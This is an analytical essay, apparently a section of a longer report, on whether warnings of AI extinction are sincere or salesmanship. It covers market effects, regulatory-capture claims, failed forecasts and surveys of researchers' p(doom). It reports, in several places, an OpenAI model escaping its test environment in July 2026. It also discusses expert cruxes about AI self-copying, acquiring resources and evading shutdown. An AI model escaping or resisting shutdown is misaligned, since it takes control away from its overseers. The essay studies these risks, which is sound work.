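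Ball argues more convincingly that technology companies cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. Jacobin adds that the danger helps people who consider themselves conscientious justify the work, because they can say that someone worse would otherwise build the technology first. AI companies also hire many people who already think AI is the most important technology in history, so their staff's views, even when sincere, are not a random sample of expert opinion.

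### The advertising argument, premise by premise

Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He meant critics who accept a company's boasts but call the result bad instead of good. The journalist Joseph Bernstein noticed the same pattern in alarm about Facebook. People who said its political adverts had swung elections were repeating Facebook's claim to advertisers that it could persuade anyone of anything. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* applied Bernstein's point to OpenAI in 2023, and Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied Vinsel's word to AI.

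The argument has three premises:

1. A product that could destroy civilisation sounds extraordinarily powerful.
2. Apparent power attracts investors, customers and staff.
3. AI companies know this and exploit it.

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, defends the first two premises in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. He doesn't need the third, because he thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not anybody intends them to.

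Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give the first premise some support, because extinction headlines made readers rate AI as more capable of causing harm. The experiments did not measure whether readers also thought AI more capable of useful work, and Serazio's joke depends on that step. People can believe that a virus could wipe out civilisation without thinking it useful. The extinction argument is also about future systems, and it includes the admission that developers don't know how to control what they are building, which is unlikely to appeal to a bank that wants software to follow instructions.

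Companies' paid advertising suggests that they don't think fear sells subscriptions. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Some offered help with a book club or a eulogy. The argument that warnings work as advertising is therefore more plausible for investors, who are buying a share of future power, and for recruits who want to work on something momentous.

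### Does the money follow the warnings?

Anthropic's growth is consistent with the second premise, but we can't tell what its revenue would have been if its leaders, who warn more often than those of other AI companies, had kept quiet. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that the company's annualised revenue was $65 billion in August 2026, more than seven times the figure at the end of 2025. He attributes the growth partly to demand for its coding tools, which customers can test for themselves. At most, we can conclude from these figures that the warnings have not ruined Anthropic.

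Nobody appears to have published a study of investment, share prices or customer demand after warnings of extinction. Research on neighbouring questions exists:

- Campos-Martins (2024), in *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, looked for moments when the shares of major American AI companies became volatile together while the rest of the market did not. These moments coincided with acquisitions, product launches, new versions and regulation.
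- *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined returns around major model releases. Firms whose shares move closely with AI gained on other firms, and the difference was larger around releases.
- *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted 7,787 articles from *The Wall Street Journal* by type of AI risk, then tested whether investors earn a different return for holding shares sensitive to each type of news. The answer varied with the type of risk, but the study did not single out warnings by AI companies.

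Alarming stories about AI can move share prices. Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026) reports that DoorDash, American Express, Uber and Mastercard all fell by at least 4% in February 2026 after a "doomsday memo" about AI mentioned them. None of them is a frontier AI company, so the falls show what investors thought AI might do to other businesses. They don't show whether a warning enriches the company that issues it.

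An event study of how warnings affect share prices would be hard to do well. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still planning to list their shares, so neither had a daily price that could move when Coxon resigned, and researchers would have had to use the prices of listed partners and suppliers. Warnings also tend to come out alongside new models, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The effect on customer demand would be easier to study. Researchers could offer business buyers the same model with and without a statement from its maker about extinction, and record which they would pay more for.

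Without such studies, both sides argue from what companies choose to do. The forum post on AI executives argues that if warnings of doom sold products, every company would issue them, but Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek do not. It also lists xAI, but that is a poor example because *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech* points out that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has warned of extinction for over a decade. The pitch could also work for some companies without every company using it, since a firm can sell itself as the careful one only if its competitors look careless.

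The same post notes that Dario Amodei published a very optimistic essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in 2024, when Anthropic was trying to raise money. A company that believed fear attracted investors would have chosen a different theme. But the essay also promised enormous power, and Jacobin regards utopia and extinction as two versions of the same story about machines that surpass people.

At least one prominent investor thinks the warnings are bad for business. In August 2026 Gavin Baker complained that Amodei was turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centres. Amodei replied that warnings were not the main cause, and that the industry had a "crisis of trust" because it had not yet delivered the benefits it promised. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* describes the early warnings as partly a sales tactic and says executives are now telling everyone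 to calm down. Perhaps fear helped these companies attract money when few people had heard of them, and then became a liability once the public disliked them. That would fit the record, but a theory that explains both warnings and reassurance as salesmanship can be tested only if it specifies in advance which one to expect.

### Regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry or company bends regulation to its own advantage. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups. The idea is that fear leads to strict rules, and Anthropic can afford the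 lawyers and testers needed to meet them while smaller competitors can't.

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei replied more fully a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming startups made no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

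The exemption is strong evidence against the accusation in the case of SB 53, because the law doesn't cover small firms. Anthropic could still gain an advantage from regulation in other ways. It already employs many safety researchers, so a rule could cost it less than it would cost a competitor of similar size. Amodei has also called for rules that address the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and which compete with the models Anthropic sells. He says, though, that the rules should leave room for open-weight models.

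Sacks repeated his charge in August 2026 and warned that a licensing agency, "a DMV for AI", would create long queues of models awaiting approval. That is a reasonable prediction for a system in which every model needs a permit, but SB 53 requires companies to publish documents and creates no such queue. Kahn replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite strict food safety rules, but conceded that large chains probably find it easier to comply. A proper test of the accusation would estimate how much each bill Anthropic has lobbied on would cost firms of different sizes.

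Other critics think the companies want less regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophe so that politicians neglect discrimination and deepfakes, a version of the distraction hypothesis. He contrasts them with the American tobacco executives who decided in 1953 to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He points out that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning of extinction in September 2023, praised voluntary rules moments later, and within months was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act.

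That sequence is suggestive, but governments had other reasons to soften the act, including fear of falling behind economically. Kayser-Bril also observes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe, which he takes as a sign of how novel the AI companies' trick is. But this is at least as good a reason to doubt that the warnings are a trick, since an industry that had long frightened the public concluded that fear was bad for it.

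Sacks and Kayser-Bril can both be right only if they are talking about different rules. A company might welcome a rule requiring tests for catastrophic risks if it already runs those tests, while resisting liability for biased decisions. But warnings are an unreliable way to get either result, because the company doesn't control how a frightened government responds. In June 2026, for example, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Warnings also create legal risks. A person who sues for negligence generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a chief executive's published prediction of it would help prove this.

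### Failed forecasts and open warnings

In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, a shepherd boy raises false alarms for fun until the villagers ignore him, and then a wolf comes. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published by the campaign group Pull the Plug, the writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) says that technologists have warned for years about lost jobs, unimaginable risks and loss of control, and that "None of that has come to pass". He also lists other bad predictions. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) says that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong.

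Some of the predictions on Jones's list did fail, such as Bill Gates's 2004 claim that spam would be gone in two years. But the dates given in the extinction warnings have not arrived. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger put the odds at more than 10% within ten years. The 2023 pause letter set no date. Jones is also too quick to dismiss loss of control. The OpenAI escape that Engagious's focus groups heard about is a small version of what the warnings describe. Kahn reports that it happened in July 2026 and that the target was another AI company, Hugging Face.

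A decade without extinction would be only weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the risk is 10%, as he says, or 0.1%, as a sceptic says. The probability of survival is 0.9 on the first view and 0.999 on the second, so by Bayes' rule, survival should lower the reader's confidence in Hubinger's estimate from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999), or about 47%. If Hubinger had said 95%, their confidence should fall to about 5%. Survival would therefore do much more to discredit someone who had confidently predicted extinction by that date than someone who had called it plausible.

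The public is unlikely to do this calculation, and warnings of extinction are especially easy to misjudge. Nobody would be left to record that such a warning had been correct, so anyone who looks back at past ones will find only those that have not come true. A warning with no date, on the other hand, can't be proved wrong, however many years pass without a disaster. People who issue warnings could protect their credibility by naming smaller events they expect first, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, and giving a date by which they expect each one.

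### GPT-2

The best-known supposed false alarm in AI concerned misuse rather than extinction. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. The company published a small version but held back the full one, saying people might use it to generate misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam and abuse. Journalists wrote headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer-science graduates had published a replica.

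The warning was a modest forecast. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and promised to review it after six months. It said that people might misuse the model, and the lack of misuse by November could mean that the fear was exaggerated, that the delay helped, or that GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing. Far better models later made fake text easy to produce, so OpenAI was roughly right about the type of harm but expected it from too early a model. Many people, though, remember OpenAI as a company that called a harmless program too dangerous to release. Companies have since withheld other models, and critics can cite GPT-2 each time.

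GPT-2 also shows why the advertising claim is hard to test. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI five months after the announcement. The publicity may have helped, but the model itself was impressive, and OpenAI had created a new company in March to accept such investments.

### What tornado warnings show

Weather forecasters have much better data on false alarms. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are followed by no tornado in the area warned. This proportion, the false-alarm ratio, differs from place to place. In a 2009 study of tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties in places with different ratios, allowing for other influences such as the strength of the tornado.

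Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%, depending on how Simmons and Sutter measured the ratio. The most likely explanation is that people who had sheltered during false alarms were slower to shelter again, though the study did not observe what people did.

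Later research is less clear. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and reported in 2019 that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they took shelter. Residents didn't know the ratio and thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Surveys may miss an effect that shows up in casualties, because people don't always do what they say they do. But the result suggests that false alarms damage trust only if people notice and remember them.

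With AI as with tornadoes, people judge a new warning partly by what happened after earlier ones, but the two cases differ in several ways. Residents learn within an hour or so whether a tornado came, and may hear many warnings in their lives, whereas an AI warning can go a decade without being confirmed or refuted. One government agency issues tornado warnings, while AI warnings come from rival companies, academics and campaigners, whom the public may or may not treat as a single source. Taking shelter from a tornado is also easy and protects the person who does it. The size of the effect Simmons and Sutter found therefore can't be applied to AI.

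Polls don't yet show that warnings steadily lose their effect. In YouGov's series, concern about extinction fell until late 2024, as it might if people were tiring of warnings. It later rose again, which would not have happened if people had permanently stopped listening.

Experiments on weather forecasts suggest that stating a probability can limit the damage. In a 2015 study by the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Those who were also shown the probability of freezing followed the advice they were given more often and made better decisions. People who are given a probability know beforehand that the event may well not happen. Hubinger gave a probability, but Coxon's more famous post gave a date and the word "could". If people are still here in 2031, many who saw the post will probably remember the date but not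 that the post said "could".

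## How AI researchers respond to arguments about extinction

In the 2010s many prominent AI researchers dismissed talk of extinction. The best-known remark came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, who in 2015 compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He was arguing that nobody could usefully work on the problem yet, and he left open whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

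A year later Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to show that the profession agreed. He asked the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, about two-thirds thought it would take more than 25, and a quarter said never. The headline on his article said that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, who considered it a threat, pointed out that he had asked when it would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous.

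### Why the subject was bad for a reputation

AI research had twice lost much of its funding after its leaders promised too much, so researchers distrusted anyone who talked about human-level machines. People who warned of extinction assumed that such machines would be built. The best-known of them were also outsiders to the field, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the self-taught Eliezer Yudkowsky, and newspapers illustrated their views with pictures from the *Terminator* films. A young researcher who took up the subject risked looking like a science fiction fan.

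She would also have struggled to publish. Machine-learning conferences reward results that others can measure, and nobody could run experiments on a superintelligence. If she was right, her colleagues were helping to build something that might kill them, and it would have been awkward to say this to people who would decide whether she got her next job.

Some of this distaste persisted after the 2010s, even among people who take the risk seriously. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complains that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. He says they used off-putting language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it.

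Researchers' anonymous answers were less dismissive than their public remarks. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2016, a year after Ng's remark. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Of the respondents, 48% wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI, and 12% wanted less. Many of the concerned researchers may have thought they were in a small minority, because few colleagues voiced such concerns openly.

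The tone of researchers' public discussion still doesn't match the probabilities they give in surveys. The forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* says that this discussion seems "wildly out of step" with the idea that half of them see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from their own work. A commenter doubted that the survey data supported the inference. A researcher's survey answer may not be what they believe after weighing everything, including the chance that the whole argument is confused. If the commenter is right, researchers who answer 10% and carry on as before aren't necessarily hiding anything.

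### One survey, several medians

The most quoted survey by Grace and colleagues dates from October 2023. According to AI Impacts, the research group that ran it, the survey went to 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question. The researchers randomly gave respondents different versions of the question about extinction.

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
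|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing that outcome | 10% | 19.4% |

The last result is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was more pessimistic to begin with. Naming a mechanism probably made extinction easier to imagine. The medians also exaggerate the difference, because most people answer in round numbers and a small shift in answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. The means differ by only about three percentage points.

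Asking people for the chance of extinction as a percentage may raise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely human extinction was by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they gave a percentage, but about one in 15 million when they gave a "1-in-X" chance. AI researchers are more used to small numbers, so the effect on them may be much smaller. Still, a researcher who thinks extinction is very unlikely may type 1% or 5% because 0.0001% looks silly.

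People disagree about whether the survey's respondents represent AI researchers as a whole. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, refused an invitation to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics refused for the same reason, the survey will overstate how worried the profession is. Grace says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. The response rate alone can't settle this, since it doesn't show which researchers didn't take part.

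Researchers' median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Surprisingly, it did not change between the last two surveys, even though the date by which researchers gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. If Ng's argument about timing had been the main reason for the low estimates, the estimates should have risen as that date moved closer.

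Grace ran the survey again in 2024, and the 1,580 answers that Scott Alexander summarised presumably come from it. Their median of at least 10% may not reflect a change in opinion, because the median was already 10% for the 2023 version that asked about losing control.

The older figures remain the usual benchmark. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared AI models' estimates with those researchers gave in 2023. The models' median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than the researchers'. Models learn from human writing, some of which discusses these same surveys, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the researchers' answers. A survey of researchers that month found that most wanted to slow or stop the most advanced work, but this is a view about policy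 that someone could hold with a p(doom) of 2%.

### The thing that worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London object to asking researchers for probabilities at all (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They argue that such questions hide how uncertain and divided researchers are, and treat them as if they had special knowledge of the future. They therefore included an open question in their survey, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

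Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, the survey team invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. It published its first results in 2025. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, while the 4,260 responses analysed came from about 4.3% of those invited. The sample is broader than Grace's because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

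Of the 3,718 people who answered the open question, 3.4% named existential risk. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%), the impact on jobs (7.1%), the public's misunderstanding of AI (5.4%) and hype (5.1%). One respondent complained that people see AI as an evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

The UCL result is compatible with a median estimate of 5% or 10%. A researcher who gives extinction a one-in-ten chance may still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. American voters show a similar gap between believing in the risk and ranking it first. Karanam, a member of the UCL team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not", but the survey shows only that few researchers rank extinction as their top concern.

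The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One respondent in the last category feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems became more capable, which Grace's question would have grouped with extinction. The five categories add up to at most 12%, since one answer could fall into several. That is more than any single category in the UCL results, but a fair comparison would combine other related categories too. Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use together account for nearly 25%.

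Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable were more likely to worry about extinction. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Of the UCL respondents, 51% agreed that it is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Those who did not were five times as likely to name hype. But people who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so this belief seems to go with fear in some researchers and impatience in others.

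O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Researchers with that view have an obvious reason to give extinction little thought. But the data are from 2024 and early 2025, and models have since become much more capable, so researchers' views may have changed.

Researchers are more hopeful about AI than the public, but many also see high risks. In the UCL survey, 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% in an official survey of the British public. Wiblin's interview with Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew Research Center, describes the gap between the American public and AI insiders as "night and day". O'Donovan and colleagues also discuss a study by Luye Bao and colleagues, which asked 2,352 AI scientists about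 risks and benefits separately and found that 40.9% saw both as high, about twice the share among the public.

### Tools and agents

These surveys show how far researchers disagree, but don't explain much of why. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind their estimates. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses (about 10%). Most invitees had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also invited doctoral students, some of his own contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

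Vael Gates had presented AI researchers with arguments for existential risk in 42 interviews. Field used an AI model to pick out the researchers' objections from the transcripts, and turned the most common ones into nine statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Here are six of the statements.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
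|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
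| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a *controllable tool*. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. They also wanted AGI sooner. People in the second saw AI as an *uncontrollable agent*. They expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to take catastrophe seriously. A person who thinks of AI as a tool will find the extinction argument strange from its first step, which assumes that an AI could want to stay switched on.

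The clusters are tendencies rather than separate camps. Since 77% said researchers should be concerned and 43% said catastrophic risks are overstated, at least 20% must have said both. Someone could hold both views if they think the danger is real but dislike how campaigners talk about it. Only 17% thought safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

Safety researchers differ sharply from the rest in the table, but there were very few of them. Their averages are all consistent with a group of seven people, several of whom may have come from the same fellowship.

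### Does ignorance explain the scepticism?

Field also asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. Of the respondents, 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. Fewer knew *scalable oversight* (23%), which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, or *instrumental convergence* (21%), the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Only 8% knew *coherent extrapolated volition*, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

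Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had "heard of" instrumental convergence, which is wrong. By Field's own figures, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so the other 37% knew at least a little about it. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with specialised terms from outside safety. About four in ten knew little or nothing about empirical risk minimisation or Markov random fields, which are ordinary topics in machine-learning courses.

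People who knew the safety ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. People more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to be less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

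His data fit that explanation, but they fit others too. Researchers who already worry about extinction have more reason to read about it. Those who expect AGI soon may both worry more and read more, without the reading having changed their minds. Safety researchers learn the terms at work, and they may have chosen that work because they were already worried. The link also doesn't appear in every study. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found no significant relation between how much audience members had heard about the subject and how worried they were before the event.

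Field's survey included an experiment that could have distinguished between these explanations. He gave each respondent one of four texts at random, then asked for their opinions again. Three were warnings: Russell's essay *Of Myths and Moonshine*, Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and part of *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes very rapid progress. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article on preventing AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or extinction.

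Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed anything short of a large effect. A few minutes' reading is also a poor substitute for years of familiarity. A better test would be to offer randomly chosen researchers a place on a course about alignment and ask for their views a year later, including those who dropped out.

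The experiment found no evidence that the warnings put researchers off the subject, though it was too small to rule that out. Some respondents disliked what they read, and one wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Others objected to extrapolating a trend on a graph, which challenges a particular argument for rapid progress but not the claim that a superintelligence would be hard to control.

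### What researchers like to read

If style is part of the problem, researchers should respond better to some texts than to others. Gates and Burns (2022) tested this in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They showed introductions to AI safety to 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and asked how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

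The researchers' favourite was *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley. Steinhardt starts from a fact his readers already know, that models gain new abilities as they grow, and argues that engineers should therefore take some thought experiments seriously. A talk by Gates came second, and an appeal by Sam Bowman, a language researcher, to others in his field came third. Two pieces by people from outside machine learning came last. In one, Ajeya Cotra compares humanity to a child who has inherited a company and must hire an adult to run it. In the other, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for existential risk from a chain of premises and estimates the probability of each.

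Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred material that was more technical, less philosophical and aimed at people like them. The ranking alone doesn't show which of these qualities mattered. The favourites also tended to claim less, so readers may have liked their modest conclusions rather than their technical prose. The study didn't show that anybody became more worried, and participants may have rated one organiser's talk more highly out of politeness. Field's readers liked Russell's essay best of their four texts, but it came only fifth of eight in Gates and Burns's study. Steinhardt is a good first choice for a campaigner to send a sceptical engineer, but the evidence for this is only 28 people's preferences.

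Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the most famous converts, seem to have been persuaded more by progress in AI than by written arguments. Both had known the arguments for years, but they began to warn publicly in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown how quickly models were improving. Hinton said he had previously thought that AI smarter than people was decades away. But better models did not have this effect on everyone, as the unchanged median in Grace's surveys shows.

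### Weeks of argument

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether sceptics and worried experts disagree about AI risk because they rarely listen to each other for long. It brought together 22 people in an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Half the participants were experts on AI or related risks who were worried about AI. The sceptical half were mainly *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The two groups therefore differed in expertise as well as opinion, and most of the sceptics were not AI researchers.

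The participants each spent roughly 25 to 100 hours on the project, reading background material, discussing it and trying to explain the other side's position. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. Both could summarise the opposing arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain such a wide gap.

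The organisers then looked for *cruxes*, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if evaluators found this, and the worried group would become less worried if they did not. Yet most of the disagreement was about things that nobody will observe by 2030, and the organisers calculated that learning the answer to this question would close the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point on average.

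The sceptics and the worried group disagreed about how fast the world can change. The sceptics noted that large changes usually take longer than enthusiasts expect and that killing every human being is very difficult, and they wanted strong evidence before changing their view. The worried group thought it natural to expect danger from building something more intelligent than its makers, and wanted strong evidence that it would be safe. The two sides could therefore look at the same facts and still disagree about who had the burden of proof.

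The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. So most of the sceptics thought AI could eventually do serious harm, but doubted that it would cause an existential catastrophe *this century*. This is closer to Ng's position than to the view that the whole idea is absurd.

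An OpenAI model escaped from its test environment in July 2026. This is relevant to their crux, though escaping once falls short of copying itself and resisting shutdown. Asking the same 22 people the original questions again would be useful. If the sceptics who said such evidence would change their minds have not changed them, the crux mattered less to them than they thought.

### AI company staff and the public

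*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published comparison between people who build the most capable AI models and the public. It compared Anthropic's employees with American adults. According to a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the samples were 1,334 employees from all departments and 10,980 adults, both surveyed in August 2026. The questions covered what AI will be able to do, how widely people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save and how easily displaced workers will find new jobs. They did not cover catastrophe or people's fears about AI.

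The two groups differed widely about what AI would be able to do by 2030. Among the staff, 91% expected it to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff thought it would be able to do at least 80% of their present work, compared with 5% of American workers. The two groups differed much less about the consequences. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

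The true gap on capability may be even wider, because the researchers left out "don't know" answers, which 12% to 21% of the public gave, depending on the question. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34% of all adults. The staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

The polling firm Morning Consult asked 7,613 American adults the same questions on 17–24 September, after that month's warnings had begun. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any question. This rise is consistent with the advertising argument, which is that warnings make AI sound more powerful. But other news that month may also have affected the answers, and both samples came from a panel that people had volunteered to join.

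The extinction argument rests partly on high expectations of AI, so Anthropic's staff have more reason than most people to consider its conclusion. The survey doesn't show how many of them accept it. An employee who expects Nobel-level AI by 2030 might look forward to cures for cancer, or might share the fears that Evan Hubinger and others at frontier AI companies have expressed publicly. Adding a question about extinction, in Grace's wording, would have allowed a comparison with other researchers as well as with the public.

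## What happens when employees raise extinction risk at work

In August 2026, Anthropic surveyed its staff about what AI would be able to do, but didn't ask whether it might kill them. Within weeks, several employees publicly answered that second question under their own names. Two years earlier, all the then-current OpenAI employees who signed a letter about the risk did so anonymously. Staff may have become braver, and their employers had also made it easier to speak.

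### Why staff keep quiet

Employees in most industries hold back concerns. In 2003 the management researchers Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, 85% of whom had at least once felt unable to raise a problem with a boss. The reason they gave most often was fear of being seen as troublemakers or complainers. At an AI company, "doomer" can be such a label. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the warnings of September 2026, told Mills that "the word doom is kind of silly". He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private.

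Staff also have a financial reason to stay silent. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, which *vests*, or becomes the employee's own, over time. Employees who resign in protest forfeit their unvested equity, and those who stay and issue a warning may reduce the value of shares they already own. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggested that a warning from an Anthropic researcher could complicate the company's planned share listing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems aware of the problem. In August 2026 Mills reported that the company was asking job candidates a blunt question about money because Amodei worried that people were joining for the wrong reasons. The question might select staff who are more willing to speak, although most applicants can guess which answer the interviewer wants.

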